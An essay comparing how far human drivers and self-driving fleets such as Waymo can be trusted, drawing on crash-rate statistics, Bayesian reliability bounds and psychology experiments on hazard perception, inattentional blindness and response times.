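The other two sources are a technique's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which is usually weak on its own. All four have rough counterparts for people. An eye test and a driving test are forms of validation, a second examiner checks the first, an insurance history records successes and failures, and an instructor gives an expert opinion.

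Durán and Formanek admit that they can't measure how much each source contributes or say where the chain of justification ends. A validation test can be no more reliable than the labels on its images, and somebody has to check those labels. In driving, part of the chain can end in facts that are much easier to establish than the original judgment, such as whether the car hit anyone. There is no such end point for near misses and hazards that nobody noticed.

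Critics who require explanations do not think a good record is enough to justify trust. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand, because an explanation added afterwards to an opaque model may not match what the model computes. The best argument for this view is that understanding a model helps people anticipate its failures in new situations. Suppose a detector relies on the painted stripes of a crossing to recognise pedestrians. Its record at crossings might be excellent, yet it would miss people who cross elsewhere. An engineer who knew how it worked could predict those failures.

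A reliabilist can reply that an explanation also needs testing. Engineers could erase the stripes from recorded images and see whether the detector still finds the people. That experiment would expose the fault even if nobody fully understood the network, but somebody first has to suspect the stripes. Partial knowledge of how a judge works therefore helps people decide what to test, even when they can't follow the whole process.

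### Whether people can explain themselves

If we trusted only judges who could fully explain their judgments, we could not trust human drivers either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. A driver who says "I braked because I saw a shoulder" may also be inferring a plausible cause.

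Other psychologists have disputed how far this goes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises the review as selective and argues that participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted could explain the results. Some researchers also defend reports people give during a task, when they have had less time to forget or invent. That defence hardly applies to a braking decision, which takes about a second. The evidence concerns reports about mental processes, so it gives no general reason to dismiss a driver's report that something moved beside the van.

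Both judges are therefore opaque in Humphreys's sense, and opacity alone gives no reason to prefer either. They differ in how outsiders can learn about their failures. Engineers can save a car's sensor data, change one detail and run the same network again, but they can't retest a person as if the scene were new. Many cars also run the same version of the software, so each car's record is evidence about the others, although an update may make part of that record obsolete. Outsiders are more familiar with people, so a passenger can often tell when a driver is tired or distracted, whereas a network may fail on an image that looks ordinary to the passenger.

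### What drivers can learn from experience

Experience seems to be the obvious reason to trust a driver who can't explain a judgment. Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein the skill of professionals such as firefighters. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is predictable enough and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities, which takes prolonged practice with quick and clear feedback. How confident the person feels is not a reliable guide to whether the judgment is right.

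A predictable environment in this sense can still be uncertain. Poker players never know the next card, but some moves reliably improve their chances. Likewise, a ball rolling into the road is a useful cue even if a child follows it only occasionally. Most driving probably meets the first condition, because traffic follows rules and people tend to look before they cross.

The second condition holds for some driving skills and fails for others. A driver who turns the wheel too far sees the result at once and corrects it, thousands of times a year. Drivers learn much less from passing parked vans. Suppose a driver passes 20 vans a day and a child steps out in front of the car once in 100,000 passes. At 7,300 passes a year, that happens about once every 14 years. About half of such drivers would go ten years without it happening, and in that time they would see the same outcome whether or not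 they slowed down.

Drivers can fail to learn from near misses, even though these are more common than collisions and so offer more chances for feedback. A driver who doesn't notice a child waiting behind a van doesn't notice the near miss either, and one who swerves in time may credit skill or blame the child. A driver can therefore become expert at steering while remaining a novice at judging hidden hazards, and feel equally confident in both.

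The conditions also apply to machines, with some adjustment. A thousand cars that each passed 20 vans a day would meet about 73 such children a year, and engineers could use all 73 to train one network. The quality of the feedback depends on the recordings, though, and a hazard that no sensor detected may never enter the training data. People also pool their experience, through driving lessons and films of hazards.

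A driver may know how children behave from being a parent, without ever having met a child in the road, which is a reason not to judge drivers by their driving practice alone. But only a test can show whether a parent uses that knowledge at the wheel. Kahneman and Klein's conditions identify where to expect expertise, but they can't replace measuring how well a particular driver performs.

### Experts against formulas

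Psychologists have made many such measurements for another kind of judgment, predictions about people. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

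A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, whereas a person may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. City streets have stretches of both kinds of environment in which Kahneman and Klein expect rules to beat people. One is where cues are weak, because people struggle to detect them and apply them consistently. The other is where events are highly predictable, because people's attention lapses, which is one reason driverless trains suit airport terminals.

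The results transfer only partly to driving because most of the formulas used facts that somebody had already coded, such as age or number of previous arrests. The hard part of the scene at the van is deciding whether a dark shape is a child. Those formulas had no such task, so we learn little about it from comparing formulas with parole boards. The results are more relevant to the next stage, when a driver already knows that a child of about twelve is standing still and facing the road, and has to estimate the chance that the child will step out.

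Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every week, and then he breaks his leg. Anyone who hears of the accident knows to ignore the formula, which doesn't account for the injury. Drivers regularly meet exceptions of this kind, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But people who are free to overrule a formula may also do so when nothing unusual has happened, and become less accurate. Tests are again needed to show whether a driver can tell a real exception from an imagined one.

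### Whether blame makes a driver more reliable

Some people trust a human driver more than a neural network because the driver can go to prison for killing a child. This makes the driver more reliable only if the threat of blame makes people more careful. The threat can affect what drivers choose to do, such as how fast they pass a van or whether they pick up a phone, but it can't remove the noise in their eyes or let them see through the van. Self-driving car companies also face lawsuits and the loss of permits, and they can respond by changing the software in every car.

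When a driver or company has no safety record, incentives such as the fear of blame are some evidence of how carefully they will act. Once there is a reliable record, these incentives add little, because the record already includes their effect. Suppose that over the same distance on the same streets, human drivers injure ten children and an automated system injures six. Those ten injuries happened even though the drivers knew they could be blamed, so giving human drivers extra credit for being blameable would count the effect of blame twice.

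Accountability also matters apart from reliability. An injured child's family may reasonably want someone to answer for what happened, and in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned of a "responsibility gap" when a machine that learns causes harm its makers couldn't predict. Legislators can close part of that gap. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company behind an authorised self-driving car will be responsible for how it drives. A company can pay compensation and correct a fault, but it can't feel remorse, and some families may find a fine a poor substitute for seeing a driver in court. But if the figures of ten and six were right, keeping human drivers for that reason would mean accepting four more injured children.

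## How much driving it takes to establish a level of safety

The invented figures of ten children injured by the human driver and six by the automated system would not establish that the automated system was safer. If the two were equally safe, drove the same distance and injured 16 children in total, chance alone would give the automated system six or fewer about 23% of the time. Serious crashes are so rare that chance can substantially affect a safety record even over many millions of miles.

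Raw crash counts also mislead when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road. A safety claim has to use crashes per mile, and its strength depends on how many miles it is based on.

### What a clean record proves

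Statisticians usually treat crashes as a Poisson process, in which every mile carries the same small chance of a crash and no crash affects the chance of another. If the rate is λ crashes per mile, the probability of exactly k crashes in n miles is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

The probability of no crashes is therefore e^(−λn). Setting this at 5% and solving for λ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

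e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A driver with no crashes in 1 million miles can claim, with 95% confidence, a crash rate of at most 3 per million miles. The 95% means that a driver with a higher true rate would have crashed at least once in that distance more than 95% of the time.

If crashes are independent, their total still follows a Poisson distribution even when the chance of a crash varies from one mile to the next, and the bound applies to the average rate over those miles. The bound is too optimistic when crashes cluster, for example when one software fault can cause five crashes in a single storm, because the count then varies more than the formula allows.

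In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or 275 million miles, without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

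Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Over that distance, there would be about 120 deaths with human drivers and about 96 with the fleet. The gap of 24 is only about two and a half times the typical random variation in the fleet's count. Larger improvements take fewer miles to show. An exact Poisson calculation with the same requirements gives about 1.8 billion miles for a fleet that halved the death rate and about 570 million for one that cut it by 80%.

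### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026. It says its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo's cars had 3. The percentages for individual cities suggest that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

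An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8. A fleet would have three or fewer such crashes only 2.5% of the time if its true average were 8.8, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.6. Even 8.8 crashes would be about 85% fewer than the 58 expected. Waymo's figures to March 2026 also imply 3 crashes, but against about 50 expected, so the upper end of the interval would be a reduction of about 83%.

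This interval accounts only for chance. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown crashes were serious, the low end of the interval would fall to about 77%. The human benchmark, which Waymo derives from police records and local mileage, could also be wrong. If it were twice as high as it should be, the low end would still be about 70%.

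The results are much less certain for some cities than for others. The table gives the one-sided 95% limit, which equals 3/n where there were no serious crashes. The crash counts are inferred from Waymo's percentages.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Actual | Highest compatible rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 19% |
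| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Los Angeles record rules out a rate higher than about a third of the human rate, but the Atlanta record is still compatible with a rate well above the human one.

Deaths are rarer still. Driving 271.3 million miles without a death would only put an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles on the rate. The US rate for 2025 was almost the same, at 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). It fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to the early estimate in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

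The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appears to have been the Waymo's fault. In January 2025, a collision in San Francisco between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. In Arizona that September, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo, fell into the road and died. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

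The Dallas crash happened after Waymo's mileage count ended, so the count includes two fatal crashes. The exact interval for two events is 0.24 to 7.2, or 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo's true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than twice it. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Even if its cars really cut the death rate by 80%, they could pass the 570-million-mile test only with two or fewer fatal crashes over the whole distance, and they have already been in two.

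The comparison is also uneven because the national rate counts people killed, while the fleet's record counts its cars in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two cars in a fatal crash. Waymo illustrates the difference with US police records for 2022, which show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo's cars have driven little or not at all.

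### Combining the record with other evidence

Engineers know more about a system than its mileage. They have simulations, track tests and knowledge of its design, and Bayes' rule lets them combine this evidence with the record. Let r be the fleet's rate as a multiple of the human rate, and let E be the number of events that human drivers would have had over the same distance. A convenient prior for r is a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two settings, a and b, and an average of a/b. After k events, the average becomes

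(a + k) / (b + E).

The prior acts like an earlier record in which the fleet had *a* events where human drivers would have had *b*. The table compares an open-minded assessor (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) with a sceptical one (*a* = 4, *b* = 2), taking the comparison for deaths at face value.

| Assessor | Estimate of r before any driving | After 3 serious crashes against 58 expected | After 2 fatal crashes against 3 expected |
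|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Sceptical | 2.0 | 0.12 | 1.20 |

Both assessors now estimate that the fleet has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. They still disagree about whether it has more or fewer deaths.

When there is little driving data, the conclusion depends on the prior. In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this to argue that testing can't establish extremely high reliability. If an assessor knows nothing useful about the failure rate beforehand and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the assessor should give it only an even chance of lasting another t hours.

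Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year about aircraft software, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. One test system would take 114,000 years to run for that long. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because confirming that the failures were independent would take just as much testing.

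Matching human drivers is a much easier target than meeting the aircraft standard. Human drivers' rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles works out to one death per 3.6 million hours at 25 mph. Waymo's cars would drive that many hours in under six months at their spring 2026 pace. The 1993 arguments therefore don't rule out showing that a fleet is as safe as human drivers. Showing that cars meet the aircraft standard would still be impractical, since it would take about 75 billion miles without a fatal crash.

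### Reasoning from the worst prior

Few assessors could defend an entire prior, but many could defend one or two beliefs. Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states those beliefs, then uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a fleet's rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most p, a less demanding level. After n miles without an event, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the good rate that makes a clean record least likely. It puts the rest just above p, where a clean record is most likely among the unacceptable rates. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p should then be at least

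θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Human driving causes 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of that. The fleet must then drive about 75 million miles without a death for the assessor to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts with 50% confidence, the fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death, and if the assessor starts with 10%, about 520 million. Good evidence from design and simulation can therefore replace a lot of driving, but only if the assessor can justify the initial 90% confidence.

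The method gives much lower confidence once events occur. If the stated beliefs allow a rate of zero, the worst prior puts θ there, and a single event then rules out zero and leaves only unacceptable rates. The assessor can avoid this by also stating a minimum possible rate. With a minimum of 1% of the human rate, two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would still cut the 90% assessor's guaranteed confidence to about 2%. The worst prior behind that figure is implausible because it assumes that every good system is almost perfect. The 2% is better read as a warning that the stated beliefs were too few to support a conclusion.

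The result also depends heavily on what counts as an event. If the assessor counted only fatal crashes that the fleet caused, and there were none, the same formula would give 99%. A fair comparison would then also have to leave out crashes that human drivers didn't cause. If that halved the human rate, the formula would give 97%.

In 2022 Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini extended this reasoning to gradual deployment. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a system will never cause a fatal crash, and assumes nothing else about its crash rate. Even under the least favorable prior consistent with that belief, after n miles without a fatal crash, the chance of driving another n miles without one is at least 97%, and the chance for another n/10 miles is at least 99.6%. This supports expanding a fleet in steps that are small compared with the miles it has already driven, provided that the new miles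 resemble the old ones.

### When past miles support future ones

A software update can suddenly break that resemblance. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics. Combining them is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the fleet has prevented, but it can hide a bad release. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At their overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 34 such crashes in that distance. If an update doubled the rate, they would have about 68. That increase would be obvious in the three-month count, but it would raise the average over the whole record only from 0.67 to 0.80.

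Waymo's fleet now drives enough in a single quarter to provide some evidence about serious injuries. Its successive totals imply no new serious crashes in one three-month period of 51 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 11. By the zero-event bound, Waymo's rate was at most 28% of the human rate, even without data from earlier software. For deaths, the same mileage would give a bound of 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. A claim that a new release prevents deaths must therefore be based on data from older releases or on other evidence.

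Engineers can strengthen the link between past driving and new software by replaying recorded scenes with that software. Replays can reveal faults only in scenes the fleet has recorded, and retraining a neural network can change its judgments in situations its engineers didn't mean to affect.

Moving to a new city raises the same problem, and insurers have a standard way of handling it. They estimate a city's crash rate by giving its own record a weight Z and the average of all cities a weight 1 − Z, where

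Z = w / (w + K).

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is larger when more of the variation comes from chance rather than real differences between cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this formula to 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in four cities. Phoenix, with an estimated 47 million miles, got a weight of 0.46, so even there the average counted for more than the city's own record. Austin, with 7 million, got 0.12. Jang split the fleet's recent miles among cities in proportion to their cumulative totals, which probably gives too few miles to fast-growing cities like Austin and overstates their crash rates.

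To estimate crash rates in cities with no record, Jang used a model that gives more weight to data from cities with similar streets and allows risk to change with each software release. Its 95% range was 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles for Miami and 0.2 to 3.9 for Denver. The central estimates for Miami, Denver and Boston were all 1.2 or less, although no city in the data had a rate below 2.9. This is probably because the estimates leave out the effect of the main software version, which the model associates with about six times the baseline rate. An insurer shouldn't use those central estimates, but the ranges are reasonably wide given how little data from four cities can show about a fifth.

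Waymo's results differ between cities. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rates were 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction in San Francisco. A forecast for a new city therefore depends on which crashes the forecaster counts and how closely the city's streets resemble those in the cities already studied.

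A new type of road can bring hazards that were absent from the earlier miles. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven few freeway miles. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction zones. Millions of miles on city streets include no freeway lane closures, and for a hazard that a fleet has never encountered, n is zero and 3/n gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

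### One program and millions of drivers

Researchers can pool the miles of all cars that run the same software, but they can judge a person only on that person's own miles. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year, roughly the American average, covers 675,000 miles in 50 years. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, 87% of such drivers would have no serious crash in that time. At twice that rate, 75% would still have none.

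A driver would need to go about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that they were no worse than average, and driving that far would take more than 1,000 years. Minor crashes are more informative because they are more common. At 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, about 900,000 miles without one would be enough, but that is still 67 years of driving.

Insurers get around this by pooling people who share an age group or claims history, much as Jang pools cities. They can measure a large group's average precisely. With 36,640 deaths in 2025, for example, random variation in the national total is only about 1% either way. A passenger in a stranger's car can therefore know a lot about how safe the average driver is while knowing almost nothing about how safe that particular driver is.

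A passenger in a driverless taxi can know much more about the program driving the car than about a human driver, but every copy of the program has the same faults. If one human driver in 1,000 sees badly at dusk, the danger is limited to one car in 1,000, whereas a similar fault in a fleet's software affects every car out at dusk.

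## Experiments on what human drivers see, miss and believe they saw

A single driver's crashes are too few to measure how well that driver sees. Researchers can instead show people recorded or simulated hazards, sometimes more than 200 in half an hour, and count how many they detect.

### What a driver can see in one glance

People need very little time to notice danger. In *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*, Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020) showed drivers snippets of dashcam video, some with hazards such as a moose running into the road. MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes the procedure. The 49 participants sat at a toy steering wheel and pedals, and pressed the brake if they had seen a hazard or the accelerator if they hadn't. The first snippet lasted 750 milliseconds. The researchers shortened the next snippet after each right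 answer and lengthened it after each wrong one, to estimate how long each person needed to see the video to detect a hazard.

Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds of viewing time to detect a hazard, and drivers aged 55 to 69 needed 403. In a second test, the younger group needed 388 milliseconds to choose whether to steer left or right around the hazard, and the older group needed 605. A car at 50 km/h travels about 8 m in 605 milliseconds. These figures don't include the time it takes to look up from a phone or move a foot to the brake.

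Wolfe and colleagues conclude that people take in a road scene as a whole instead of checking it object by object. But Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that people given a quick glance sometimes missed pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, especially in crowded scenes.

Drivers also have to judge what other people are about to do, and experience seems to help. According to *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists*, experienced drivers look at more of the clues to a developing hazard than novices do, and sooner. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* cites studies in which novices spotted hazards about as quickly as experienced drivers but took longer to respond. People who rate a hazard as more dangerous also tend to respond faster. A novice might therefore see the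 child beside the van as soon as an experienced driver would, but be slower to realise that the child may step out. This evidence about reading intentions is indirect, because eye movements don't show what people concluded.

Several theories hold that drivers avoid collisions by predicting them several seconds ahead (Song and Wolfe, 2026, *When do real road hazards become predictable?*). The glance experiments suggest that people can also recognise many hazards once they are in view, without having predicted them.

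### Looking without seeing

Drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle often say they looked and saw nothing coming. One explanation is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else.

Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018), in *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, tested this explanation by asking people whether situations photographed from a driver's position were safe or unsafe. Near the end, they added an unexpected motorcycle or taxi to a photograph and asked whether people had noticed it. *Inattentional blindness* (2018) reports 56 participants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Motorcycles Are Missed Because Drivers Aren’t Looking for Them* reports that 65% of those shown the motorcycle missed it, compared with 31% of those shown a taxi in the same place.

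If about half the participants were shown each vehicle, the difference of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The motorcycle was also on the far side of a median and posed no threat, so participants lost little by ignoring it. In follow-up experiments, more people noticed the motorcycle when it seemed to be moving into their lane. The 65% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of drivers who would miss a motorcycle about to hit them.

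In *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) studied a more dangerous moment, pulling out at a crossroads. Drivers in a simulator built around a full-size Mini approached the crossroads while vehicles came from both sides at 30 mph. The researchers first estimated how far away a vehicle had to be for each driver to pull out half the time. They then sent vehicles from that distance, stopped the simulation as the driver began to pull out, and asked what had been coming.

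In two experiments, 75 drivers each faced two motorcycles. The drivers failed to report 24 of the 150 motorcycles (16%), even though they were already pulling out in front of them. They failed to report only four cars.

In the second experiment, 45 of these drivers wore eye-tracking glasses. They failed to report 16 motorcycles but had looked directly at 11 of them, for about as long as they looked at motorcycles they did report. On average, 2.2 seconds had passed since their last look at an unreported motorcycle, compared with 1.0 second for a reported one, and they had turned their heads more often in between. Robbins and colleagues suggest that these drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it.

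They could also have looked at it without taking it in. *Pilot Study on Gaze Characteristics of Older Drivers While Watching Driving Movies* warns that looking at a place doesn't mean the brain has processed what is there. Eleven cases can't show which explanation is right, particularly as the drivers decided how long to wait before pulling out. An experiment that varied the wait would be a better test. Either way, a driver can reduce the danger by looking again just before moving.

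### Judging when a vehicle will arrive

A driver who remembers the motorcycle must still judge how soon it will arrive. One clue is how fast its image grows. A vehicle of width w at distance d fills an angle of about w/d radians, and if it approaches at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of about

w × v / d².

Because the distance is squared, the image hardly grows until the vehicle is close. In the 1990s Errol Hoffmann and Rudolf Mortimer found that drivers could tell they were closing on a car ahead once its image was growing by about 0.003 radians per second. The table applies this threshold to vehicles heading straight for the driver.

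| Vehicle | Speed | Distance when growth is noticeable | Time until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 30 mph | 90 m | 6.7 s |
| Motorcycle, 0.8 m wide | 30 mph | 60 m | 4.5 s |
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 60 mph | 127 m | 4.7 s |
| Motorcycle, 0.8 m wide | 60 mph | 85 m | 3.2 s |

A fast motorcycle is the worst case because it leaves the driver the least time between noticing its speed and its arrival. Drivers at a junction have other clues, such as movement against the background, so the figures are approximate. Radar avoids the problem by measuring speed directly.

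People also tend to judge that smaller objects are further away and will arrive later, which psychologists call the size-arrival effect. Robbins and colleagues cite it as a possible reason drivers accept smaller gaps in front of motorcycles. Their own participants didn't, and would pull out half the time at a distance of between 82 and 86 m for both cars and motorcycles. But every vehicle was travelling at 30 mph, so participants could have relied on distance alone, and the experiment couldn't reveal errors in judging speed.

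### Hazards that hardly ever happen

Airport screeners and radiologists miss targets more often when they are rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found the same effect with road hazards. Their participants watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second, reported whether each contained a hazard, and then learned whether they were right. Half of the clips contained a hazard in one session, and 4% did in another.

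| Condition | Participants | Missed when hazards were commoner | Missed when hazards were rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 4%, feedback on every clip | 16 | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| 50% against 4%, feedback on misses only | 16 | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| 50% against 4%, no feedback on clips | 16 | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| 50% against 4%, chance to correct answers | 16 | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| 10% against 1%, feedback on every clip | 32 | 36.6% | 56.9% |

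In the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards were rare. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare, a difference that could be due to chance. So participants could tell hazards from ordinary scenes about equally well in both conditions, but they were more reluctant to report a hazard when hazards were rare. Most of the effect remained when participants could correct their answers, so it wasn't caused by pressing the usual button out of habit alone.

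This reluctance was sensible for the task, which showed the word "incorrect" after either kind of error. A person with a d′ of 2.53 trying to get the most clips right would have missed about half of the rare hazards, more than the participants did. On the road, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If participants had treated a miss as 24 times as bad, the best criterion would have been midway between the averages for hazardous and empty scenes, and they would have missed about 10% of the hazards.

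Feedback on each clip encouraged people to overlook hazards, although quick, clear feedback usually improves judgment. Without it, the difference between 23.6% and 26.6% was small enough to be due to chance. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers give themselves similar feedback whenever they brake and then realise they didn't need to. In the last experiment, the researchers warned half of the participants that people often miss rare hazards, and found no significant difference between them and the others.

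The effect also occurs with very dangerous hazards. In the later experiments reported in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people reported the most dangerous hazards more often than mild ones, but at every level of danger they reported a smaller share of hazards when hazards were rare.

Rarity may also help explain why drivers overlook motorcycles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* describes an experiment in which Vanessa Beanland and colleagues asked 40 adults to look out for motorcycles and buses in a driving simulator. Half the participants encountered many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half encountered the reverse. Drivers were slower to detect whichever vehicle was rare. Because the experiment reversed which vehicle was common, motorcycles' smaller size can't explain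 the whole result.

### From video clips to ordinary driving

Drivers clearly miss fewer than 57% of the hazards they meet on the road, or they would have far more than 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. A driver normally watches the road continuously rather than for a third of a second, and can slow down to get a better look. Other road users also prevent some crashes by getting out of the way.

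Clips can also make the task too easy. In the experiments on rarity, each hazardous clip ended just as the driver who had filmed it began to respond. The researchers chose this point so that sudden braking or swerving wouldn't give the hazard away, but it meant the test left out hazards that the driver never noticed. The participants also knew that hazards would appear, even when only one clip in 100 contained one. Real emergencies are much rarer than that.

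A simulator lets people steer and brake, but they still know that someone is watching and that nobody can get hurt. Its graphics may also leave out cues that drivers use, such as a child's expression. These tests are therefore better for comparing conditions, such as rare and common hazards, than for estimating what share of hazards drivers miss in ordinary traffic. Even in a comparison, the measured effect may be too large or too small if people behave differently when they are at risk.

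### Darkness, age, alcohol and phones

Darkness can prevent a driver from seeing a pedestrian at all. In 2005 Joanne Wood, Richard Tyrrell and Trent Carberry asked ten younger and ten older people to drive round a closed circuit at night and respond when they recognised a pedestrian. With dipped headlights and glare, drivers recognised only 5% of pedestrians dressed in black. Without glare, they recognised every pedestrian who wore reflective strips that showed the movement of their limbs. The experiment used real headlights and real people, but the drivers knew to look for pedestrians, so they may have recognised more of them than other drivers would.

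Age has a less consistent effect. Horswill, Marrington and colleagues (2009), in *What factors account for age-related decline in hazard perception ability*, gave 118 Australian drivers aged 65 or over a video test and found that response times rose with age. Much of this increase was linked to drivers' ability to see faint contrasts and take in information across a wide area. Eyesight and attention may therefore be a better guide to hazard perception than age.

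Older drivers may also compensate. *Effects of driver age and experience in abrupt-onset hazards* compared 28 young drivers with 12 older ones. The older drivers took longer to look at a sudden hazard, but the two groups' overall response times did not differ significantly. With only 12 older drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. *Older drivers adapt their thinking to improve road hazard detection* (Shipman, 2017) reports that older drivers were slower and less accurate than younger ones, but adjusted their criterion for reporting a hazard as traffic grew heavier.

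The best estimates of alcohol's effect on driving come from crashes, since researchers can't ethically send drunk people into traffic. Richard Blomberg and colleagues compared drivers who had crashed in two American cities with drivers who passed the same places at the same time of day and on the same day of the week. They estimated that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the legal limit in most US states, was about 2.7 times as likely to crash as a sober one. That figure includes the effects of poorer perception, poorer control and greater willingness to take risks.

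Phone conversations slow drivers' reactions even when their hands are free. In 2008 Jeff Caird and colleagues combined 33 studies with about 2,000 participants and found that phone tasks added an average of 0.25 seconds to response times. At 50 km/h, that is an extra 3.5 m before the driver starts to brake. Hand-held and hands-free phones had similar effects. Reading or typing a message adds a different danger, because a driver looking at the screen can't respond to a child who steps out.

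### How long drivers take to respond

Response time usually means the time between a hazard's appearance and the driver's first movement of the brake or steering wheel. The best-known experiment is by Paul Olson and Michael Sivak, who in 1986 placed a strip of foam about 90 cm long just beyond the crest of a hill. Green describes their method in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*. The participants were 49 drivers aged 18 to 40 and 15 aged 50 to 84. They thought they were in a general study of driving until the foam came into view about 46 m ahead.

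The median driver took about 1.1 seconds to press the brake, and 95% of drivers responded within about 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 m in 1.1 seconds and 22 m in 1.6. The younger and older groups were equally fast, but the older group included people in their fifties, whose vision may not have declined much.

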